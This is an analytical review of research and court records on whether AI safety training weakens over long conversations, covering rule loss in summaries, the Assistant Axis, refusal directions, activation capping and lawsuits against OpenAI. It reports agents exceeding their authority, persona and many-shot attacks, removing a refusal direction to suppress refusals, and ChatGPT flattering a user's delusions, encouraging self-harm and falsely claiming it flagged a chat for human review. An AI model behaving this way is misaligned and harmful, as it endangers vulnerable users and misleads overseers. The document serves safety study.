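GLM seemed safe in the main test because it wrote summaries that kept the rules. With DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules about half the time. The acting model also matters, though Chen attributes the failure to the summary alone. In the first row, Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek did when both used DeepSeek's summaries.

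Context length did not cause these failures. GLM broke no rules with the full 5,900-token context. It broke them in 60% of cases when a summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen put the rule back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern. Agents never exceeded their authority with the full context or with a summary that stated the limits of that authority, but did so 87% of the time when the summary omitted those limits. Both experiments made summaries fail on purpose or kept them very short. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

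The effect of summarizing also depends on where a rule appears. Many systems don't summarize the system prompt, and violations of rules placed there did not increase. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rules came from a user's message, 45 when they came from a stored memory and 33 when they came from a tool's output. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, a 2026 paper, attributes the loss of safety rules to summarizers that treat them like the surrounding text. Repeated summarizing makes the loss worse, since halving a text five times leaves only about 3% of it.

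*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how an agent's rules were lost over repeated summaries. Of three kinds of rule given to the agent, an average of 0.92 were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summarization instructions explicitly asked the model to keep the user's constraints.

Losses were smaller in a sample of 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a summary. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second AI judge. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a lost description from the files it has already written, but those files may not mention an order to leave the production database alone.

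## Measurements inside the model

A transcript can show that a model changed its behavior late in a conversation, but not why. Its safety training may have stopped working, or it may only have lost track of a written rule. Researchers look for the cause in the numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes. They need access to these numbers, so they mostly use open models, which are smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

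### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (Llama 3.3 70B has 80). After each layer, the model has a list of several thousand numbers for that token, called its activations. These numbers act as coordinates for a point, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. The space has several thousand dimensions, but distances and angles in it can still be calculated.

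Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in this space. To find the direction for a property, a researcher averages the activations for texts that have it, does the same for texts that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other. The projection then measures how far any new activation $h$ lies along that direction $v$:

$$\langle h, v\rangle = h_1v_1 + h_2v_2 + \dots$$

In two dimensions, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (1, 3)$, the projection is $0.6 + 2.4 = 3$.

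The projection of a model's activations onto a direction may correlate with a behavior even if the direction has no effect on it. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations along that direction while the model is running and check whether the behavior changes too.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used these methods to locate a model's trained character among the other characters it can play. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A second model checked which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over those. They also collected answers from each model with no role assigned.

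The team then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main one ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and reviewer, and the default assistant lay very close to the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{role-playing}}$$

This axis seems to have existed before safety training. The main directions were nearly identical in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained. When the researchers pushed pretrained models toward the assistant end, the models increasingly described themselves as something like a therapist or a consultant. Later training apparently moved the model to one end of the axis.

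The team also used prompts that assign the model a character likely to help with harm, such as an extremist. These produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Pushing the activations toward the assistant end of the axis greatly reduced the harmful answers, but the models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless reply instead of refusing.

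### Drift over 15 turns

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-style discussion of emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. The models under test had no system prompt.

The internal measurements stayed near the assistant end throughout the coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models, regardless of which of three AI systems played the user. All the conversations had the same maximum number of turns, so the number of turns alone can't explain the difference.

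The researchers next tested how well the content of a user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis in its reply. It accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Technical questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

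For the question of length, the most important result here is that the user's latest message predicts the model's position better than it predicts the change in position. This suggests that the position depends mostly on what the user has just said. If each message pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should predict the change better. A model with no memory of its earlier position could produce both figures. For example, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 for position and independent noise in each reply, the $R^2$ for change would be about 0.10 if the effects of consecutive messages had a correlation of 0.56.

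The earlier conversation may still matter despite this result, because it partly shapes the user's latest message. A user who has grown attached to a chatbot over 14 turns writes a different next message from someone who has just started talking to it. A direct test would send the same late message with and without the preceding conversation and compare the positions.

One of the team's case studies suggests that movement away from the assistant end is reversible. A prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information. This put it far from the assistant end, and it consistently answered unethical questions. After ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back into the normal range and refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs. Similarly, models that played characters for 100 rounds went back to refusing more unsafe questions.

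### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether moving along the axis makes harmful answers more likely. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked one of ten unrelated questions, which made 2,750 openings. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions.

The further a model was from the assistant end after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Much of the rest depends on which character the model plays. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, so leaving the trained character seems to make them possible, though not certain.

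These conversations had only two turns, so the effect doesn't require a long context. The 15-turn conversations are short compared with a context window of 128,000 tokens or more. AI models wrote the user's side, and real users may change subjects more, which would bring the model back more often, or they may stay on one painful subject for weeks.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold a model near the assistant end, called activation capping. At chosen layers, it changes the activations as follows:

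$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed, so the "cap" is a floor on how assistant-like the activations can be. If the projection is above $\tau$, the formula's min term is zero and the activation stays the same. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$, provided that $v$ has length one. For example, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 5$, the activation $(1, 3)$ has a projection of 3. The formula adds $2v$, giving $(2.2, 4.6)$, whose projection is 5.

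The team set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in its role-playing data, which is close to the default assistant's average. It applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's own summary of the research puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds on these same kinds of tests and reported the best combination, so a new set of prompts might show a smaller benefit.

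The prompts were identical with and without the cap, so the change in activations must have caused the drop in harmful answers. Movement away from the assistant end is therefore part of how persona-based prompts work. But a 60% reduction from starting rates of 65% to 88% would still leave 26% to 35% of prompts with harmful answers. Either the cap was too weak or something other than this axis also contributes.

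The evidence for conversations is more limited. The team replayed a few long conversations with the same user messages and the cap applied. Without the cap, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusion that they had awakened the AI, and Llama had supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With it, Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behavior, while Llama recognized the distress and suggested talking to other people. These cases connect the drift to the harmful replies, but they don't show that the number of turns caused the drift.

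### Attention to early instructions

An older explanation of drift concerns how models divide their attention. When a model computes its next token, each attention unit gives every earlier token a weight based on a match score $s_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Attention weights add up to one, so giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for others. If all scores are equal, a system prompt of 200 tokens receives 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in a context of 100,000. Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this decline causes models to abandon characters assigned in a system prompt. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of that work, models kept to such characters much less well after a few turns, as attention to the system prompt fell.

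Training can counter the decline by raising the scores of important tokens. In the example, the system prompt would keep its 20% share at 100,000 tokens if each of its tokens scored 4.8 points higher than the others, since $e^{4.8}$ is about 120. Tokens with a low weight can still have a large effect, because a few tokens can carry the information that decides the answer.

On this account, written rules should weaken as text accumulates, whatever the text is about, and repeating a rule near the end should restore it. Refusals learned in training should persist. This fits the finding that role-playing models return to their default behavior, but other results fit less well. If loss of attention were the whole explanation, Gamage's neutral tool descriptions should have caused about as much rule-breaking as the original ones, but they caused much less.

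Attention decay, at least in this form, cannot explain the movement along the Assistant Axis. Those models had no system prompt, so there were no early instructions for them to attend to less.

Another clue is which of a model's weights produce refusals. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activations separately. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied one kind of weight at a time from two safety-trained models into otherwise identical models without that training. The table shows how many of 30 harmful requests the resulting models refused. The team chose requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart without that training answered.

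| Source of the copied weights | Benchmark | Refusals with attention weights copied | Refusals with MLP weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| A safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| A safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| A safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

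Copying the MLP weights always restored more refusals than copying the attention weights. This may be partly because Llama 3.1 8B has about four times as many weights in its MLPs as in its attention layers. But with RealSafe's MLP weights, the model also refused 11 of 30 harmless requests.

If refusals depend mainly on the MLPs, they should not disappear directly when early text receives a smaller share of attention. They could still disappear indirectly, because each MLP works on activations that attention has already mixed with information from the context. Zong and colleagues tested short requests, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens in long ones.

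### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a single direction in activation space largely controls refusal. According to Zong and colleagues, they found such a direction in each model they studied. Removing it from the activations suppressed refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. In its simplest form, for a refusal direction $r$ of length one, the removal is

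$$h \leftarrow h - r\,\langle h, r\rangle,$$

which leaves a projection of zero. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that refusal involves several directions rather than one. On either view, a researcher can measure how strongly a model's activations point toward refusal before it has written a word.

If a long context weakens refusals by this route, the projection onto the refusal direction should shrink before the model complies. Two studies have tracked a similar measure as the context grew. The refusal signal in Llama 3 8B almost disappeared during the STAR conversations, and Chen and colleagues saw a similar shift away from refusal as they added examples to many-shot prompts.

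Both measurements fit the prediction, but in both the added text was adversarial. The drop in the STAR conversations doesn't look like a response to length, because most of it came in the first turn, when the context was still very short.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by placing the same harmful request after 0, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated prose. At each length, they would measure the projection of the model's activations onto the refusal direction and the output of a classifier trained to detect harmful requests from the activations. If both fell, the model would be failing to represent the request as harmful. If only the projection fell, the model would still represent the request as harmful, but this would not lead it to refuse, as Rodríguez and colleagues found when they gave models tools. If neither fell but the model complied anyway, the cause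 would lie in a later step.

The experimenter would have to derive the direction again at each context length, because a direction derived from one-line requests may not be the one that matters after 100,000 tokens. In that case, a smaller projection onto the old direction could be an artifact of the method.

### The first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal usually begins with an apology or something similar. If training makes such openings very likely after a harmful request but barely changes what follows other openings, the model will look safe until something makes it begin its answer differently.

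Suppose a pretrained model begins its answer to a harmful question with an agreeable phrase half the time, and safety training reduces this to once in a thousand. If everything after the opening stays the same, the full harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely. Its negative log-likelihood rises by 6.2, all of it in the first few tokens. Any text that makes agreeable openings common again would undo the training.

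Many-shot prompts are full of agreeable openings, so the account predicts that they will work. It also predicts that as harmful examples accumulate, the first tokens of a harmful answer will become much more likely and the later ones will change less. Anil and colleagues reported averages over whole answers, which were still in the hundreds after 64 examples. A change of six in the first few tokens would hardly be visible in such a total, but researchers with the original data could look for it token by token. Unrelated filler contains no openings to copy, so it should have little effect.

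Some existing results suggest that a model's refusal is determined early. Ri and colleagues, for example, could usually predict a refusal from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. This doesn't mean that the safety training is shallow, because a model could detect harm as it reads the request and still have several later opportunities to stop.

Models sometimes refuse after they have started to respond. In Dai and Patel's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B often copied a neutral label from the start of the example answers and then refused anyway. In *When Refusals Fail*, some agents refused only after they had used a tool. Both results conflict with the strict claim that only the opening of a response matters. They don't rule out the weaker claim that the opening matters most, because a neutral label pushes a model toward compliance much less than an enthusiastic promise to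 help does.

Shallow safety training could be a particular problem for agents, because a harmful step may come thousands of tokens after the model starts working, long past the point where it would usually apologize and refuse.

### Rarely trained positions

Models may also behave differently at positions that they rarely encountered in training. Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models all represent position by rotation. Before comparing two tokens, the model treats their activations as pairs of numbers and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match score then depends on the distance between the tokens. For one pair, with $q$ from the current token at position $m$, $k$ from an earlier token at position $n$, and $R$ standing for a rotation, it is

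$$\text{score} = q^{\top} R\big(\theta\,(n-m)\big)\,k.$$

Each pair rotates at its own speed $\theta$. A pair that rotates 0.0001 radians per token covers about an eighth of a circle over 8,192 tokens and about two full circles over 128,000. A model trained only on contexts of up to 8,192 tokens was not trained on most of those angles.

Long-context extension trains the model on longer distances, but mostly in ordinary documents. Safety examples are short, so the model has had little training in refusing far from the start of a text.

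Unlike the others, this account predicts that content should hardly matter. Blank space should do as much damage as an essay, and the damage should begin at a certain distance and affect harmless tasks too. Du and colleagues came close to testing this with masked padding, and accuracy fell sharply. But the masking may have caused part of the loss, and the tasks were unrelated to safety.

The evidence on refusals is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B failed suddenly after 128,000 tokens of harmful examples, near the end of its context window, which looks like a problem with position. But Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same window and represents position the same way, resisted the same attack. In *LongSafety*, Llama models apparently became less safe even with random words, in contexts averaging only about 7,000 tokens. Llama 3's pretraining covered such distances thoroughly, so only the narrower version of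 the position explanation, that safety examples rarely use those positions, could account for that result.

With rotary position encoding, the words of a request in the final message stay as close to one another as in a short prompt, and only their distance from earlier text grows. We would therefore expect safety training to hold up better against a plainly harmful final request than against one scattered through a document. Fu and colleagues' results only partly support this, because scattering the fragments of a request made GPT-oss-120b less safe but hardly affected GPT-oss-20b.

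A cleaner experiment would skip position numbers instead of adding text, leaving a gap of, say, 50,000 positions between a short system prompt and a harmful request. Shifting the whole prompt by 50,000 positions would not work, because the distances between its tokens would stay the same.

### The tipping-point formula

In October 2026, the press widely covered a formula that is supposed to predict when a chatbot will switch from good answers to bad ones. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, published it in the journal *Patterns* on October 8, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases on seven models, and that the researchers hope future phones will have a built-in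 warning light based on it.

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, preprint, February 2026) derives what appears to be the same formula. It reduces the model to a single attention unit and represents a whole answer as one vector, $B$ if the answer is good and $D$ if it is bad. For example, $B$ could stand for statements that the Earth is round and $D$ for statements that it is flat. The vectors $P_1, P_2, \dots$ represent the pieces of the conversation so far. The unit averages the vectors in the context, giving more weight to those that match the latest output, and produces whichever answer has the larger dot product with the average.

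After $n$ good answers, the lead of the good answer over the bad one is proportional to

$$\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T} \;-\; n\,(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}.$$

Here $T$ is a constant that controls how strongly attention favors the best match. The first term is the lead that the conversation gives to the good answer, and the second is what each further good answer takes away. Setting the lead to zero gives the tipping point:

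$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}},$$

rounded up to a whole number. If the exponential factors are equal, a starting lead of 0.35 and a loss of 0.1 per answer give 3.5, so the switch comes after four good answers. Adding text that favors the bad answer by 0.3 reduces the lead to 0.05 and brings the switch forward to one. If the lead is negative from the start, the first answer is already bad.

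Good answers can therefore reduce their own lead, which would be a genuine effect of context length. But this happens only if $B\cdot D$ is greater than $B\cdot B$, that is, if a good answer matches the bad one better than it matches itself. This is impossible for two vectors of equal length, so $D$ must be longer than $B$. Real models rescale their activations to a standard size before each attention layer, which removes most differences in vector length. Johnson and Huo say that rescaling and the other parts of the network can shift the tipping point without removing the mechanism. Even so, the condition makes delayed switching look like a special case rather than something to expect in most long conversations.

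The tests in the preprint provide little evidence about delayed switching. They covered 18 combinations of a model and a prompt, excluding controls. The bad output came immediately in 13 of them, so a rule that always predicted an immediate switch would have been right 13 times, compared with 16 for the formula. The higher figure of 15 out of 16 leaves out two cases that were too close to call, and the reported significance test compares it with a coin toss. A method with the simple rule's 72% chance of being right in each case would score at least 16 out of 18 about 9% of the time. The 18 cases also came from a few prompts used on related models, so they are not really independent.

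The six models were versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters. A bigger problem for anyone interested in safety training is that none of them had been trained to refuse anything, so the tests could show them producing falsehoods but not losing safety training. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) extends the test to Pythia-12B and reports the right timing in 19 of 21 cases, but that model has no safety training either. Johnson and Huo accept that such training could move the good and bad answers far enough apart to prevent switching for particular prompts. They add that new subjects or adversarial prompts could bring the switching back, but their experiments do not test this.

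For commercial chatbots, the preprint compares the formula with a published test in which ChatGPT often gave harmful advice. Johnson and Huo could not calculate ChatGPT's tipping point because OpenAI does not release the model's activations. The comparison therefore shows only that the general pattern is compatible with the formula, as it would be with many other theories, including the Bayesian ones.

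The proposed cause has also changed between versions. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), it was attention spreading too thin, much like the explanation for fading system prompts. In the 2026 version, it is competition between possible answers.

The press reports emphasize the order of a conversation. According to Europa Press, the researchers asked the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders, and every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The formula adds up the earlier pieces of the conversation, so rearranging a fixed set of them leaves $n^*$ unchanged. It can explain the reported effect only if the order of the questions changes the model's answers, which then become part of the context. It cannot explain the results of Dai and Patel, who found large effects of order with example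 answers they had written in advance.

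## Evidence from chatbots in public use

Outside researchers can't measure activations in commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they depend on company disclosures, transcripts shared by users and claims made in court. These records include conversations far longer and more personal than the simulated ones, but most come from cases that ended badly, so it is hard to tell whether length contributed.

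### Microsoft's limits on Bing

In February 2023, some members of the public with early access to a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine published disturbing conversations with it. The chatbot called one user an enemy and asked them to stop talking to it, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that the chatbot also declared its love for a New York Times reporter who had asked about its inner desires, and told him that he and his wife did not love each other.

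On February 17, Microsoft limited Bing chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model." After five turns, users had to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft expected this to affect few people, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day.

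Microsoft blamed confusion and did not mention safety training. The company also said that users could provoke Bing into unhelpful replies, which depends on what users say. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, questions like the reporter's moved open models away from their assistant character within 15 turns. A limit on turns helps in either case because it leaves less time for confusion or provocation. Microsoft published no rates of bad replies before and after it introduced the limit, so the limit's success or failure can't be used to tell the two causes apart.

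### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

The clearest acknowledgment by a developer is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a person to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but much later in the same conversation give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

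OpenAI said it published earlier than planned because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that spring, sued the company.

OpenAI's statement includes no failure rate, no conversation length at which failures begin and no description of any test. OpenAI has data that outsiders lack, so it may have had good grounds for its conclusion. However, the example it gave could occur even if safety training did not weaken. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one in every 1,000 messages about suicide, regardless of when the message comes. Someone who sends 10 of these messages has a 1% chance of receiving at least one dangerous reply, and someone who sends 500 has a 39% chance. For the person who sends 500, the first dangerous reply would nearly always follow many correct ones.

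OpenAI also named two problems that have little to do with a growing context. Classifiers meant to block harmful replies sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. If a person expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another, the model might not take the earlier disclosure into account. In that situation, a longer context that included the first chat could make the model safer.

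### The transcripts of Allan Brooks

The best-known long transcript comes from Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto. He had no psychiatric history and had first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments, according to a review of such cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast. In May 2025, he came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was.

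Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the transcripts, which contain over a million words, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT urged him to report security vulnerabilities to government agencies and encouraged him to build science-fiction devices such as a tractor beam. When Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on the conversation, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

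When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It told him several times that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither do this nor see whether automatic systems had flagged anything. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which answered with generic advice, including how to change what ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored.

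The false promise of human review came late in the episode, but it didn't require a long context. A model without accurate information about its own features could make the same claim in its first reply, and Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of those features. The reassurances are better evidence of an effect that builds up over the conversation, because ChatGPT produced each one from text that included the earlier ones.

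Brooks's transcripts with ChatGPT total a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens. That is more than the leading models of late 2026 accept at once, so ChatGPT can't have had the whole history in its context when it answered. Stored memories, or Brooks himself, could have kept the false discovery in the conversation after the earlier text dropped out of the context.

### Logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. Most of the chats with a known model were with GPT-4o.

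The team defined 28 categories of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash classified every message, with the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 judgments, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of chatbot messages. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered the user or affirmed the user's ideas.

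The logs contain 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages and an average of 82. The shorter half of the conversations accounts for at most 9% of the messages, so the overall percentages mostly reflect long conversations.

Moore and colleagues predicted how many messages would follow a given message from its category and its relative position in the conversation. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, and it was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. They suggest that such messages could keep people talking, or that safeguards may degrade over many turns.

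The calculation is not enough to support the second suggestion. A message a quarter of the way through a conversation always has three quarters of the conversation still to come, so once the calculation accounts for relative position, it mainly compares the total lengths of conversations with and without such messages. It would give the same result for a chatbot that claimed to be sentient only at the start of its long conversations as for one whose behavior got worse.

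Two researchers checked every message that the classifier had marked as suicidal and confirmed that 69 were. Within the next few messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. For 82 messages about violence toward others, the paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged the violence, 33.3% and 17%. These rates combine all stages of the conversations, so they don't show whether these failures became more common as conversations grew longer.

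### Whether the user or the chatbot sustains a delusion

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project, again from 19 people, to examine how each message affects later ones. In their statistical model, the log odds that a message endorses a delusion are

$$\text{log odds} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self}} + \beta_{\text{other}}\,z_{\text{other}}.$$

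Here $\alpha$ is a baseline, and each $z$ is the accumulated influence of earlier delusional messages from either the same speaker or the other one. Every new delusional message raises $z$, which then decays by a fixed proportion each turn. The coefficients $\beta$ convert this influence into log odds.

| Influence | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
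| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect on average. At the fitted baseline, a chatbot not influenced by earlier delusional messages has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. Adding 1.09 to the log odds raises this to about 19%. The result resembles how agents that inherited a record of drift continued in the same direction.

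Given these half-lives, if a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, the influence of its earlier messages on its later ones would reach 90% of its maximum after nine messages. According to this model, the recent conversation strongly affects what comes next, but the hundreds of messages before it have only an indirect effect, through what they led the user and chatbot to say later. This differs from a slow weakening of safety training as tokens accumulate.

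Mehta and colleagues did not run an experiment, since inducing delusions would be unethical, and they say that order in time does not prove cause. When a conversation stays on one subject for twenty messages, earlier messages from either side can appear to influence later ones. The classifier may add to this effect because it labeled each message using the three before it as context, so a delusion in those messages could have affected the label.

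A feedback loop between user and chatbot remains plausible. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2026) proposed that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other, and supported this with simulations. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) grouped real conversations in which an assistant might distort a user's view of reality. In most groups, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on. The assistant usually validated what the user already believed, and in the most common pattern, users sought out the distortions and built on them. This is some of the best evidence that real conversations escalate, but it doesn't show how much of the escalation comes from the user.

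### The lawsuits

The Raine case was the first of its kind against OpenAI, though a family had brought a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and isolated him from the people close to him.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Judging whether the safeguards weakened would require knowing when the referrals came and what ChatGPT said between them, not just how many there were.

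In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). If so, the model may have behaved badly from the start of a conversation. Brooks is also a plaintiff, and his case appears in the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

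A San Francisco judge combined 13 cases against OpenAI for joint handling at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the court approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft. By December 1, there were 33 cases in the group, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's statement about long conversations. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

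A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict liability for defects, or a service, as the company argues. The National Law Review notes that courts have disagreed on this question for social media platforms. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from December 1, describes OpenAI's legal responsibility as unresolved.

Other cases are proceeding separately. A federal judge has allowed a December 2025 suit over a murder-suicide to continue alongside a related state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. A court could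 accept that accusation without deciding whether long conversations weaken safety training.

### Why these records cannot isolate length

The records don't show how many long conversations went well. People who came to no harm had little reason to join a support group or a lawsuit, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. A comment under *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a study that found some good outcomes, in which 3% of chatbot users said without prompting that the bot had kept them from attempting suicide. That study collected its data in late 2021, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots, and the 3% figure is self-reported.

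A random sample of conversations would remove this problem, but users would still differ in how long they talk and how often they receive harmful replies. Suppose 99% of users send 20 messages per conversation and receive a harmful reply to 0.1% of them. The remaining 1% are in crisis, send 200 messages and receive a harmful reply to 2%. Across all users, the rate is about 0.12% for the first 20 messages. It jumps to 2% from the 21st message on because only people in crisis are still talking, even though the rate for each user has stayed the same.

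Comparing early and late messages from the same person avoids that error, but the person may also change. Someone who becomes more distressed or more convinced of a delusion sends messages that are harder to answer safely. Users may also steer the chatbot on purpose. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into many new conversations. These conversations were short at first but began with content from the old ones.

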